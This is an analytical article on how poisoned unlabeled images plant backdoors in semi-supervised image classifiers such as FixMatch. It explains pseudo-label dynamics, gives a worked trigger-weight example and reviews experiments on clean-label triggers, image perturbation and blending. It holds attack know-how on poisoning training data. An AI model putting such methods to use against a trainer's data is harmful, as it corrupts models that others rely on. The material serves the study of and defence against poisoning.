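# How pseudo-labels and consistency training can plant a backdoor in a semi-supervised model

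## How a semi-supervised model labels its own training data, and what a backdoor is

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a small labeled set and a large unlabeled set together. People use it when examples are easy to collect but slow to label. For example, a crawler can collect millions of photographs, but someone has to label each one. Labeling hospital scans requires a doctor to read them.

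Unlabeled images can make a classifier much more accurate. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, automobiles and ships, with 50,000 images for training. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 250 labeled CIFAR-10 images and got 39.12% of the test images wrong. When they added the rest of the training images without labels, the error fell to 5.07%. That is close to the 4.62% that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured in *FlexMatch* with every training image labeled. The gain is smaller on ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection. With labels for a tenth of it, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78% in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*.

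Trainers generally do not inspect the unlabeled images because, as Carlini (2021) argues in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, adding human review "eliminates the value of collecting unlabeled data". This is a little too strong, since checking a picture for an odd patch takes less work than labeling a scan. But his example of scraped data is a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. A single reviewer spending one second on each image would need about 32 years, and would probably still miss a faint pattern. Anyone who can upload a picture to a site that the trainer scrapes can put that picture into the training set.

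### One training step in FixMatch

FixMatch is simple enough to follow line by line, and later attack experiments often used it. Each training step uses a batch of $B = 64$ labeled images and $\mu B = 448$ unlabeled ones, where $\mu = 7$ is the ratio of unlabeled to labeled images.

The labeled images come first. For each labeled image $x_b$ the program makes a weak view, $\alpha(x_b)$: it flips the image left to right half the time and shifts it by up to 12.5% in each direction. The model returns a probability for every class, written $p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))$. The program compares these probabilities with the true label $p_b$, which puts 1 on the correct class and 0 on the others. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy $H$. With a label of this kind, it is just minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Averaged over the batch, this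 is the labeled loss:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

An unlabeled image $u_b$ has no $p_b$, so the program has to make one. It proceeds as follows.

1. It makes a weak view of the image and records the model's prediction, $q_b = p_m(y \mid \alpha(u_b))$.
2. It checks whether the largest probability in $q_b$ reaches the confidence threshold $\tau = 0.95$. If not, the image contributes nothing at this step.
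3. If the image passes, the most probable class becomes its hard pseudo-label, $\hat{q}_b = \arg\max(q_b)$.
4. It makes a strong view of the same image, $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$. Randomly chosen distortions change things like brightness, contrast, rotation and shear, and a further operation called Cutout blanks out part of the picture.
5. It computes the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the model's prediction on the strong view.

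The unlabeled loss collects these terms:

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\, H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, where the weight $\lambda_u$ is 1. These settings are for CIFAR-10 and similar small-image benchmarks. For ImageNet, Sohn and colleagues used 1,024 labeled and 5,120 unlabeled images per step, a threshold of 0.7 and a weight of 10.

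Suppose the model assigns the weak view of an unlabeled photograph a probability of 0.97 for airplane. That clears the threshold, so "airplane" becomes the label. If the model assigns the strong view only 0.40 for airplane, the loss for this image is $-\ln 0.40$, or about 0.92, and the update adjusts the model's weights to raise that 0.40. If the weak view's probability had been 0.94, it would have fallen below the threshold and the photograph would not have affected this update.

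In FixMatch, $\ell_u$ is both the pseudo-labeling loss and the consistency loss. Pseudo-labeling uses the model's current prediction as the training label, and consistency requires the model to give the same answer for altered copies of one image. Each update treats the pseudo-label as fixed and moves only the prediction on the strong view toward it. But both views pass through the same network, so the update also affects the network's next pseudo-label.

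The asymmetry between the views is necessary. When Sohn and colleagues used strong views for the labels as well as for training, the model diverged early in training. When they used weak views for both, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%.

FixMatch does not store its pseudo-labels. It works them out afresh each time an image comes up, and images come up very often. The standard run has $2^{20}$ steps, a little over a million, so each of 50,000 unlabeled images gets roughly 9,400 turns. An image that fails the threshold early may pass later, and its label may change in between. Early on, few predictions reach 0.95, and the labeled images do most of the teaching. (The trainer also puts the labeled images into the unlabeled pool, without their labels.)

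Nothing in the procedure checks whether the photograph shows an airplane. At the end of one run with 250 labels, 98.13% of the unlabeled images passed the threshold, and 3.47% of those that passed had the wrong pseudo-label, or about 1,700 images in a set of 50,000. The resulting model was still accurate, with an error rate of 4.84% on the test set. But because nearly every image passes the threshold by the end of training, a tampered image needs no special quality to pass.

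Papers differ in how they average the unlabeled loss. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) averages it over only the retained images, while the original formula divides by all 448. The difference is largest early in training. If 20 images pass, each has a weight of 1/20 instead of 1/448, which is about 22 times larger. A poisoned image among the first to pass would then have correspondingly more influence on training. Anyone comparing the timing of attacks across papers should check which average the code computes.

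### Four related algorithms

The attack experiments also use four methods related to FixMatch. All of them take labels from the model's current predictions and train the model to match those labels on altered copies of an image.

*MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) averages the model's predictions on two weak views of each unlabeled image. It sharpens the average into a soft label by squaring each probability and rescaling, so that 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31. It has no confidence threshold. It then blends pairs of images and their labels, a technique called mixup, and penalizes the squared difference between the soft label and the prediction.

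Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), by Xie and colleagues, also sharpens its soft labels, but it computes each one from a single weak view and applies cross-entropy to a strong view. Its threshold is 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet.

*ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) revises MixMatch by using the prediction on one weak view as the soft label for several strong views and replacing the squared error with cross-entropy. Before sharpening, a step called distribution alignment rescales the prediction so that, over many batches, each class is predicted in about the same proportion as it appears in the labeled set.

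FlexMatch is FixMatch with a separate threshold for each class. It counts the confident predictions for each class and lowers the threshold for classes that have few. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, after a warm-up period, a class with half as many confident predictions as the leading class gets a threshold of about 0.32 instead of 0.95.

Papers on these attacks are sometimes inexact about the semi-supervised methods, so the papers that introduced the methods are a safer guide. For example, Carlini lists UDA's threshold as 0.95, and Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, describe MixMatch as using a cross-entropy loss on its unlabeled images.

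### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is a learned link between a fixed pattern, called the trigger, and a class, called the target class. The trigger might be a patch in one corner of the image or a faint grid over the whole image. A perfectly backdoored model classifies every ordinary image $x$ correctly, but $f(x + T) = y_t$ whatever $x$ shows, where $f$ gives the model's predicted class, $T$ is the trigger and $y_t$ is the target class. An owner who tests the model on ordinary images will therefore see nothing wrong.

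Backdoors are one kind of data poisoning, and Carlini's attack is another. It aims to make the trained model misclassify one chosen image, and it has no trigger that would work on other images. The attack showed that an attacker can influence what a model learns through unlabeled images alone, using as few as 0.1% of the unlabeled set.

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the data by adding poisoned images, which carry the trigger, to the training set. In ordinary supervised learning, there are two ways to label these images. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and changes their labels to the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images belong to the target class and keep their correct labels, so a person who checks the labels finds no mistake.

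When the poisoned images have no labels, the distinction between clean-label and dirty-label poisoning depends on what the images show. Clean-label poisoning uses images of the target class, which the attacker expects the model to pseudo-label correctly. Dirty-label poisoning uses images of other classes, which the attacker needs the model to mislabel as the target class. Some attacks fall in between, such as Connor and Emanuele's, which blends target-class images with images from other classes in varying proportions.

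The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. It excludes images of the target class because the model should assign them to that class anyway. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each class, so a rate of 90% means that the model assigns 8,100 of the 9,000 images from other classes to the target class. A model with no backdoor will still score above zero because it makes ordinary mistakes, and a heavy trigger may cause a few more. A low rate is therefore best compared with the rate on the same test for a model trained without the poisoned images.

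Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. An attacker wants it to stay high, because a drop might lead the owner to look more closely. Clean accuracy is an average over all classes, so it can hide damage to a single class. If accuracy on one of ten classes falls by ten points, clean accuracy falls by one point. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the target class separately.

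The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images as a share of some set, and papers differ over which set. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe their rate of 0.2% sometimes as a share of the unlabeled data and sometimes as a share of all the training data. The difference hardly matters when only 100 of 50,000 images are labeled. Either way, the rate means about 100 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, or slightly less than one per batch of 448 on average. Over a full FixMatch run, those 100 images would come up more than 900,000 times in total.

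### What the attacker can do

The threat considered here is an outsider who can add images to the unlabeled set but cannot change the labeled images, their labels, the training code, or the model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues defend this choice by comparing three routes. Model poisoning changes the weights directly, and code poisoning changes the training program. Both require access to the trainer's own systems. Data poisoning requires only that the trainer collect the attacker's images. The researchers assume the attacker cannot alter the labeled set, because it is small and its owner has presumably looked at it. This assumption is reasonable when the set holds 100 images, but less obviously so when it holds 10,000.

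They also assume the attacker knows the classes and the algorithm but not the network architecture or the training data. Connor and Emanuele likewise assume the attacker doesn't know the architecture. These restrictions can determine whether an attack works. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested an earlier attack, DeHiB, which perturbs images so that a classifier will mistake them for the target class. Its success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 was 35.8% when the attacker could use the victim's labeled images to design the perturbations, and 0.9% without them.

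The attack is easier in one respect in the experiments than under the stated threat. A clean-label attacker needs pictures of the target class, and Connor and Emanuele take theirs from the CIFAR-10 training images, which match the rest of the data perfectly. A real outsider would have to find suitable pictures elsewhere, which would be easy for airplanes but might be very hard for a rare tumor.

The outsider's main handicap is that they cannot label any data. Any link between the trigger and the target class must come from the pseudo-labels that the victim's model produces. The link can form because the trigger is the only feature that all the poisoned images share.

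## How the two losses turn a trigger into evidence for a class

Suppose the target class is airplane. An attacker adds the same faint grid to a hundred photographs of airplanes and posts them where the trainer's crawler will find them. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain how FixMatch can come to treat the grid as a sign of an airplane, even though nobody labels the photographs.

Early in training, the model learns mostly from the labeled images. These are clean, so it can connect the class "airplane" only with real features, such as wings, tails and open sky. The poisoned photographs have wings and tails too, so the clearest of them pass the confidence threshold with the correct pseudo-label "airplane", and the grid has not yet affected the prediction.

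Once a photograph passes, FixMatch trains the model on the strong view, which may blank out a wing or wash out the sky. A grid that covers the whole image largely survives, though small patches often do not. The training example is now a damaged airplane and a nearly intact grid, labeled "airplane". Gradient descent lowers the loss partly by giving more weight to what remains of the airplane and partly by giving more weight to the grid. Because the airplane differs in each photograph but the grid is the same in all hundred, the updates reinforce each other on the grid.

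The weak view also contains the grid. Once the grid starts to count as evidence for "airplane", the model becomes more confident about the weak view of every poisoned photograph, including those that were below the threshold. Some of them now pass, and training on them strengthens the association between the grid and "airplane" further.

Shejwalkar and colleagues stress that a fixed grid is easier to learn than the varied appearance of airplanes. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*. This is plausible, but the argument holds even if the two are equally easy to learn, because the strong view damages the airplane's appearance more than the grid.

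A theory of ordinary FixMatch training supports this step. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a three-layer network on data in which each class has two features, such as the wheels and headlights of a car, and either one is enough to recognize the class. A network trained only on labeled images tends to learn one of the two, and it can misclassify up to half of the images that show a single feature. A network trained with FixMatch learns both. It assigns an image's pseudo-label using the feature it has already learned. The strong view sometimes removes that feature but keeps the same pseudo-label, so the network can lower the loss only by learning the other feature.

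The grid plays much the same role as the theory's unlearned feature. If that comparison holds, the process that makes FixMatch accurate also installs the backdoor. But the theory is not about backdoors, and its features appear in most images of a class, whereas a hundred poisoned images are only 2% of the airplanes in CIFAR-10.

### A worked example with one trigger weight

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

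Take a model with two classes, airplane and ship. We can express its evidence for airplane as a logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit $z$ corresponds to a probability of $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 therefore means 50%, and a positive logit favors airplane. For a poisoned image, the logits on the two views are

$$z_{\text{weak}} = c + w, \qquad z_{\text{strong}} = \tfrac{1}{2}c + w$$

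where $c$ is the evidence from the image's real content and $w$ is the weight that the model gives to the trigger. The strong view halves the content and leaves the trigger whole. At the start, $w = 0$.

The threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a logit of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. An image gets the pseudo-label "airplane" if its weak view reaches 2.94 and "ship" if it falls to −2.94 or below. In between, it contributes nothing. If it passes as an airplane, its loss is $-\ln \sigma(\tfrac{1}{2}c + w)$, and gradient descent raises $w$ by the learning rate times

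$$1 - \sigma(\tfrac{1}{2}c + w)$$

This is the probability that the model still gives to ship on the strong view. We can call it the image's push on $w$.

Now consider three poisoned images: an easy one, a middling one, and an ambiguous one that might show an airplane low over the sea.

| Image | Content $c$ | Probability of airplane on weak view at $w=0$ | Passes as airplane at | Push when it passes | Push at $w=4$ |
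|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.5 | 0.971 | $w=0$ | 0.148 | 0.003 |
| Middling | 2.0 | 0.881 | $w=0.94$ | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| Ambiguous | −1.0 | 0.269 | $w=3.94$ | 0.031 | 0.029 |

At $w = 0$, only the easy image passes. Its strong view has a logit of 1.75, or a probability of 0.852, which leaves a push of 0.148. Repeated training on this image raises $w$. At $w = 0.94$, the middling image also passes, and its push is about twice the easy image's, which has fallen to 0.063. The ambiguous image passes at $w = 3.94$. The model would classify it as a ship from its content alone, so its pseudo-label is due entirely to the trigger.

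Once the ambiguous image is included, its push at $w = 4$ is 0.029, about nine times the easy image's 0.003. The easy image still looks like an airplane in the strong view, so the model has almost nothing left to correct. The ambiguous image looks slightly like a ship, and only the trigger supports its label.

Experiments by Connor and Emanuele fit this pattern. They used small pixel changes to make poisoned images harder to classify, then added a trigger. With 500 poisoned images, attack success averaged 73.7% over five target classes when they added only the trigger, and 93.6% when they also made the images moderately harder to classify. The attack failed when they made the images much harder.

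### Cancellation and the tipping point

The attacker might also add the trigger to a picture of a ship, giving a fourth poisoned image with content −3.5. At $w = 0$ its weak view passes the threshold as a ship, so training lowers $w$. The downward push is $\sigma(-1.75 + w)$. At $w = 0$ this is 0.148, which exactly cancels the upward push from the easy image.

The balance is also stable. If $w$ drifts up to 0.2, the easy image pushes it up by 0.125 and the opposing image pushes it down by 0.175, so it falls back. The middling and ambiguous images never pass the confidence threshold, and the trigger never becomes meaningful evidence for the class.

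But the opposing image counts only while the model is confident that it shows a ship. Once $w$ passes 0.56, the image's weak-view logit rises above −2.94 and the image drops out of the loss. Whether $w$ gets that far depends on how many images push it each way. With two easy images against one opposing image, $w$ stops at about 0.41 and no backdoor forms. With three, the upward push on $w$ still exceeds the downward push at 0.56 (0.272 against 0.233), so the opposing image drops out, nothing else in the example holds $w$ back, and the backdoor grows.

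Many images can also pass at about the same time. Suppose that 5 of 100 poisoned images are easy and 95 are middling. When $w$ reaches 0.94, the total push jumps from about 0.32 to about 12.2, a nearly fortyfold increase. Real images vary more, so the jump would be less abrupt, but Connor and Emanuele saw a tipping point in their training runs.

Cancellation explains why dirty-label poisoning does badly against semi-supervised learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that dirty-label attacks with a fixed trigger failed completely. When images of ships, birds and dogs all carry the trigger, they still get the pseudo-labels "ship", "bird" and "dog", so the model learns that the trigger doesn't predict the class. Connor and Emanuele explain the failure of their most heavily altered images the same way.

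The margin between strengthening the backdoor and ruining it can be narrow. In one attack on the automobile class, Connor and Emanuele heavily altered 25 of the 500 poisoned images, and the attack became slightly more effective. When they heavily altered 125, it failed. A few confusing images can strengthen the backdoor if the other poisoned images help them pass the threshold, but with too many, the model will learn the wrong labels first.

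Shejwalkar and colleagues also use mixed labels to explain why their attack weakened when they added more poisoned images. It worked best when poisoned images made up 0.2% to 0.4% of the training data. Above that, they say, some poisoned images received arbitrary labels. The example does not explain this, since doubling the number of every kind of image would double the pushes on both sides. Connor and Emanuele used a different trigger and found that success leveled off at higher poisoning rates but did not fall.

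### Why test images flip late

The trigger can determine the labels of poisoned training images well before it can control the model's predictions on test images. Suppose a clear test photograph of a ship has content −6. With the trigger, its logit is $-6 + w$, so the model classifies it as an airplane only when $w$ exceeds 6. At $w = 4$, all three of the original poisoned images have the label "airplane", but the test photograph has a logit of −2, so the model still classifies it as a ship. The model would already classify a less clear ship, with content −3.5, as an airplane.

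Test images also keep their full content, so the trigger has to outweigh a ship's intact features, whereas during training it only has to make up for what the strong view removes. We should therefore expect attack success to rise later than the share of poisoned images with the target label, and Shejwalkar and colleagues observed this delay.

### What the example leaves out

The example holds each image's content fixed, but a real model keeps getting better at recognizing airplanes. As it improves, more poisoned images pass the threshold, but each one pushes less on the trigger. An image with content 7 would pass immediately, yet its push at $w = 0$ would be only 0.029.

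Both effects seem to appear in Shejwalkar and colleagues' results. Their attack succeeded less often on two CIFAR-10 classes that the model recognized only 72% and 65% of the time, which they attribute to a smaller share of poisoned images getting the target label. But success was also only about 65% for two classes that the model recognized well. They suspect those classes were so easy to learn that learning the trigger helped the model little.

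Wang and colleagues tested the competition between content and trigger more directly. They trained two models on the same CIFAR-10 data with 100 poisoned images, one from scratch and one starting from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images. The pretrained model was much less susceptible to the attack, especially in the first 100,000 steps. However, when Connor and Emanuele first trained their model for 20,000 steps on the labeled images alone, attack success fell only slightly. Pretraining may need to teach the model a great deal about real content before it weakens the attack much.

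The example makes several other simplifications:

- It has two classes, so every vote against airplane is a vote for ship. With ten classes, the opposing pseudo-labels may be spread over nine of them.
- The model can detect the trigger from the start, and the trigger adds the same amount of evidence to every image. A real network has to learn to detect it, and its effect may depend on the rest of the image.
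- The trigger passes through the strong view unharmed.
- Nothing shrinks $w$ between updates. Sohn and colleagues use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, so a rarely seen trigger needs repeated updates to keep its influence.

The example therefore gives the direction and order of events, but its thresholds for $w$ do not carry over to a real network.

### What each loss contributes

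We can separate the two ingredients of FixMatch's unlabeled loss and see what each would do alone.

Start with pseudo-labeling. Without a strong view, the label and the prediction both come from the same view of the image:

$$\mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\, H(\hat{q}_b, q_b)$$

An image passes only if the model already gives its class a probability of at least 0.95, so its push cannot exceed 0.05. For the easy image at $w = 0$, the push is $1 - \sigma(3.5) = 0.029$, one fifth of the 0.148 in FixMatch. The trigger also gets a smaller share of the update than in FixMatch. Gradient descent changes each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's strength in the view. In the easy image, the content has a strength of 3.5 on the weak view and 1.75 on the strong view, while the trigger has a strength of 1 on both, so the strong view doubles the trigger's update relative to the content's.

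Now take consistency alone. Suppose the model's raw probability on the weak view serves as a soft label for the strong view, with no threshold and no rounding to a single class. The push on $w$ becomes

$$\sigma(c + w) - \sigma(\tfrac{1}{2}c + w)$$

This has the same sign as $c$, however large $w$ gets. The easy and middling images still push $w$ up, but the ambiguous image always pushes it down. At $w = 4$, the model gives the ambiguous image's weak view a probability of 0.953 for airplane and its strong view 0.971, so the consistency loss lowers the strong view's probability toward 0.953, a push of −0.018. FixMatch rounds 0.953 up to a hard pseudo-label of 1, which changes the push to +0.029, so the ambiguous image now pushes $w$ up too.

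In FixMatch, pseudo-labeling assigns the poisoned images their class and treats a confident guess as certain. With consistency training, the model still has an error to correct after it becomes confident, and that error occurs where the image content is weak and the trigger is strong.

Ordinary learning also depends on combining pseudo-labels with consistency training. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Sohn and colleagues measured an error rate of 49.78% for pseudo-labeling alone and 54.26% for a method that only requires consistency between two weak views. FixMatch, which combines the two approaches, had an error rate about a tenth as high. A trainer who dropped one of them to get rid of the backdoor would therefore also lose much of the model's accuracy.

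However, a backdoor does not always need the strong view. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested their trigger on ordinary supervised learning, with correct labels on the poisoned images. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 99.8% without strong distortions and 88.9% with them, so the distortions evidently damage the trigger somewhat as well as favoring it. In supervised learning, a backdoor can form without them because the labels are used from the first step, when the model is still unsure and its errors are large. A pseudo-label is used only once the model is confident about the image, and by then only the strong view can produce a large error.

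Wang and colleagues came closest to removing one component. They replaced FixMatch's unlabeled loss with complementary learning, which trains the model on the classes an image does not belong to. The method still takes its labels from the weak view and trains on the strong view, but it has no threshold and no single hard label. On CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labels and 100 poisoned images, attack success fell from 93.8% to 1.2%.

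This is good evidence that the link forms through the unlabeled loss, and it suggests that the single hard label matters a lot. But clean accuracy also fell from 94.2% to 86.4%, so the model seems to have learned less from the unlabeled images about wings as well as grids. Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger can easily become linked to one class, but less easily to the exclusion of all the others. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the best classifier is the same for both losses. If those assumptions hold, the protection must come from how training proceeds.

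### Why a hundred images can be enough

With 100 poisoned images among 50,000, about two in five training steps include no poisoned images. But Shejwalkar and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps, enough to show the model each image about 1,800 times and the 100 poisoned images about 179,000 times in total.

The trigger has to be repeated many times because $w$ grows more slowly as it rises. In the worked example, with a learning rate of 1, showing the easy image ten times brings $w$ to 0.94. Showing the easy and middling images about 90 more times each brings it to 3.94. Showing all three images roughly another 160 times each brings it to 6, where the clear test photograph of a ship begins to flip. These counts show why an attack that fails in a short training run may succeed in a longer one, but they are not predictions, because a real learning rate is much smaller and FixMatch averages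 over the batch.

The other reason is that almost nothing in the training set contradicts the trigger. The 49,900 clean images do not contain it, so in the example they have no effect on $w$ at all. Compare a natural cue such as blue sky. A model that relies too heavily on sky to recognize airplanes will make mistakes on birds and ships, and training will correct it. Clean images offer no such correction for the grid. (In a real network, features share weights, so clean images will have some indirect effect.)

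Self-training on unlabeled data can also stop a model from relying on a misleading cue, as *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) shows under suitable conditions, including a reasonably accurate starting model. The models it studies learn the cue from labeled data, then train on their own predictions for unlabeled data in which the cue no longer goes with the class. In the backdoor attack, by contrast, the labeled data are clean and the misleading link exists only in the unlabeled data.

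Repetition may also explain why Connor and Emanuele found that attacks succeeded more often in FixMatch than in supervised learning, where one would expect the fixed labels to help the attacker. When they added triggers to otherwise unchanged images, attack success averaged 73.7% in FixMatch, where the model had to infer the labels, and 32.9% in supervised learning, where the labels were correct throughout. Each image appeared about 900 times in the FixMatch run and 100 times in the supervised run. The runs also used different learning-rate schedules, so a fair test would have to match both the schedule and the number of repetitions.

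The number of times a model sees poisoned images does not by itself determine whether an attack succeeds. Connor and Emanuele's attacks failed below a poisoning rate of 0.6%, or 300 images. Over their 100,000 training steps, 300 images come up about 269,000 times, roughly 1.5 times as often as the hundred images in the successful attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Connor and Emanuele placed their trigger only in the four corners of the image and made the images harder to classify, and either choice could raise the number of poisoned images an attacker needs. A trainer therefore cannot treat 0.6%, or any other single figure, as a safe level of contamination.

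## What training runs show about when the trigger takes hold

If the worked example is right, a backdoor should start slowly and then grow fast. Two 2022 studies of real training runs broadly support this.

### A slow start and a sudden jump

Connor and Emanuele trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labeled images. They added a trigger to 500 unlabeled images of the target class (1% of the training set). The trigger appears in all four corners, so it looks the same after a left-to-right flip, and part of it usually stays visible when the image shifts. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, about a tenth of the standard length, and reached around 90% accuracy on clean images.

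For many training steps, adding the trigger to test images had little effect. Then attack success rose rapidly to a high level and stayed there. Connor and Emanuele also sorted the poisoned images into three groups by their pseudo-labels: confident in the target class, confident in another class, and below the confidence threshold. At first the target-class group grew steadily. Then nearly all the other images quickly moved into it, including some that the model had confidently assigned to another class.

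When poisoned airplane photographs all switch to the airplane class together, the likely cause is something they have in common, and the trigger is the obvious candidate. A model that was only getting better at recognizing airplanes would also move these photographs into the right class, but we would expect it to do so gradually, starting with the clear ones and reaching the ambiguous ones much later.

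For comparison, Connor and Emanuele trained the same kind of network by ordinary supervised learning, with every poisoned image given the target label. Attack success climbed gradually from early in training, with jumps when the learning rate dropped. The learning rate in FixMatch falls smoothly, so a scheduled drop cannot explain the jump in attack success there. The runs also differed in batch size and length, so the comparison is not fully controlled. The contrast still makes sense, because a supervised network learns the target class from all 500 poisoned images from the first step, whereas in FixMatch each image has to pass the threshold first.

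A checkpoint saved just before the jump would have a low attack success rate, but the finished model could still have a strong backdoor. Likewise, an attack that has failed after 100,000 steps in the experiments might succeed later in a full run of a million.

The measured curve may also lag slightly behind the real change, because Connor and Emanuele tested a running average of the network's weights, as is usual with FixMatch. An average takes time to reflect a sudden change, so the jump was probably a little earlier and sharper with the current weights.

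### How far altering the images helps

Connor and Emanuele also varied how strongly they altered the poisoned images. They calculated the pixel changes to make a separate network misclassify each image. A strength of 8/255 means no color value moves by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The changes push an image away from its true class, but not toward any particular other class.

The percentages below are averages over five runs, each with a different target class.

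| Strength of alteration | Attack success in FixMatch | Attack success in supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| None, trigger only | 73.7% | 32.9% |
| Moderate (8/255) | 93.6% | 82.6% |
| Strong (32/255) | The attack fails | Higher still |

With a slight alteration of 1/255, average attack success in FixMatch was high. Success was very high for several target classes but low for airplane, automobile and ship.

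Strong alteration has opposite effects in the two columns. In supervised learning, the label stays fixed while the image content becomes less useful, so the model relies more on the trigger. In FixMatch, the alteration also changes the label. At 32/255, the model confidently assigned most of the poisoned images to classes other than the target. Because the alteration does not push images toward any one class, these labels were scattered over many classes, and the trigger did not help predict them.

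This comparison is some of the best evidence that pseudo-labels control whether the attack works. The poisoned images have the same alterations in both columns, and the main difference is whether their labels come from the attacker or the model.

In a second set of experiments, Connor and Emanuele blended each target-class image with a randomly chosen image from another class. When the other image made up 20% of the blend, average attack success was high, but the attack was weak against a few classes. At 40%, the attack worked consistently. At 60%, it failed, and clean accuracy began to fall. The best average attack success they report is 96.9%, which also appears in their later workshop paper, *Exploring Vulnerabilities of Semi-Supervised Learning to Simple Backdoor Attacks* (2023).

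Pixel changes and blending damage an image in very different ways, so Connor and Emanuele looked for something the two had in common. They trained a separate classifier on CIFAR-10 with all of its labels and measured how often it still classified the altered images correctly. When pixel changes and blends left similar shares of images correctly classified, attack success was also similar, so the kind of damage seems to matter less than its effect on the labels.

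These averages are a poor guide to the damage a trainer can expect from a typical attack. Attack success tends to jump, so a run can easily end up either high or low, with little in between. The 73.7% average for unaltered images, for example, could come from four runs at 90% and one at 8.5%. Connor and Emanuele report very high success for some target classes and much lower success for others.

### Images that start a backdoor and images that strengthen it

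When all poisoned images are altered equally, stronger alterations make the images harder to recognize, which should make the model rely on the trigger, but also make their labels less consistent, which should make the model ignore it. To separate these effects, Connor and Emanuele mixed lightly and heavily altered images in one attack.

They distinguish between images that start a backdoor, like the easy airplanes in the worked example, and images that strengthen it, like the ambiguous ones. A starting image gets the target label from its own content, while a strengthening image falls below the threshold or gets the wrong label until the trigger brings it into the target class.

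Connor and Emanuele tested the idea on the automobile class, keeping the total at 500 poisoned images:

- Starting from unaltered images, they replaced 25 with images altered at 16/255, and the attack became more successful. When all 500 were altered at 16/255, it failed.
- In another test, they replaced 50 unaltered images with blends that were 55% from other classes. This made the attack much more effective.

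The kind of confusion seems to matter as well as the amount. In the experiment described earlier, 125 images altered at 32/255 made an otherwise successful attack fail. But when Connor and Emanuele used 125 blends that were 60% from other classes, the attack improved, and it failed only when all 500 images were blends of this kind. Their pseudo-label counts show that the model confidently assigned fewer of these blends to a wrong class than it did images altered at 32/255, which may explain the difference. An image below the confidence threshold has no effect until the trigger raises the model's confidence enough to include it, whereas an image with a confident wrong label trains the model from the start not to link the trigger to the target class.

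This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The mixing experiments cover one target class and one poisoning rate, and Connor and Emanuele do not report repeated runs. They also infer each image's role from how much they altered it. A more direct test would be to remove the confusing images from a run shortly before the jump and check whether the jump still happens.

A trainer who skims the unlabeled set and deletes the strange-looking pictures may remove many of the strengthening images. But the starting images are ordinary photographs apart from the trigger, and they can often plant a backdoor on their own.

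### Whether the pseudo-labels move first

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the other study that followed the attack through training, published as a preprint in 2022 and at a computer vision conference in 2023. They trained FixMatch with 100 labeled CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, and put the trigger on 100 unlabeled ones. Their trigger was the faint grid over the whole image, and it changed no color value by more than 20 out of 255. After 200,000 training steps, the median attack success over five runs was 88.1%, compared with 0.0% for a model trained without poisoned images. Clean accuracy was 93.5% with the attack and 91.1% without it, so it would have given the owner no reason to suspect an attack.

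To see how the attack developed, Shejwalkar and colleagues took horse as the target class and plotted attack success against the pseudo-labels of the poisoned images. In the preprint, they report that the pseudo-labels shifted toward horse as training went on and that attack success followed "with some delay", which they attribute to the time the model needs to learn the trigger. The conference version describes the same experiment but omits the remark about the delay. Neither version gives the length of the delay in steps.

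Their measure of the pseudo-labels is also poor. The plot shows the average class number of the poisoned images, but CIFAR-10's class numbers, which run from 0 to 9, are only names. An average of 6 could mean that six in seven images are labeled "horse" (class 7) and the rest "airplane" (class 0), or that half are labeled "deer" (class 4) and half "ship" (class 8), with no horses. Since the average settles at 7 as attack success rises, most images probably end up labeled "horse", but the curve doesn't show what share had that label at any earlier point. Connor and Emanuele's count of images in each group is much more informative.

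For ReMixMatch, which uses soft labels, Shejwalkar and colleagues plotted a better quantity, the average probability of horse that the model gave to the poisoned images. It was low early in training, possibly because distribution alignment keeps the model from favoring any one class. It became very high once the model had learned what horses look like, and the model then learned the trigger as well, in the same order as in FixMatch. The FixMatch plot shows an average class number instead of a probability, so the two plots are a weak basis for deciding which algorithm has the longer delay.

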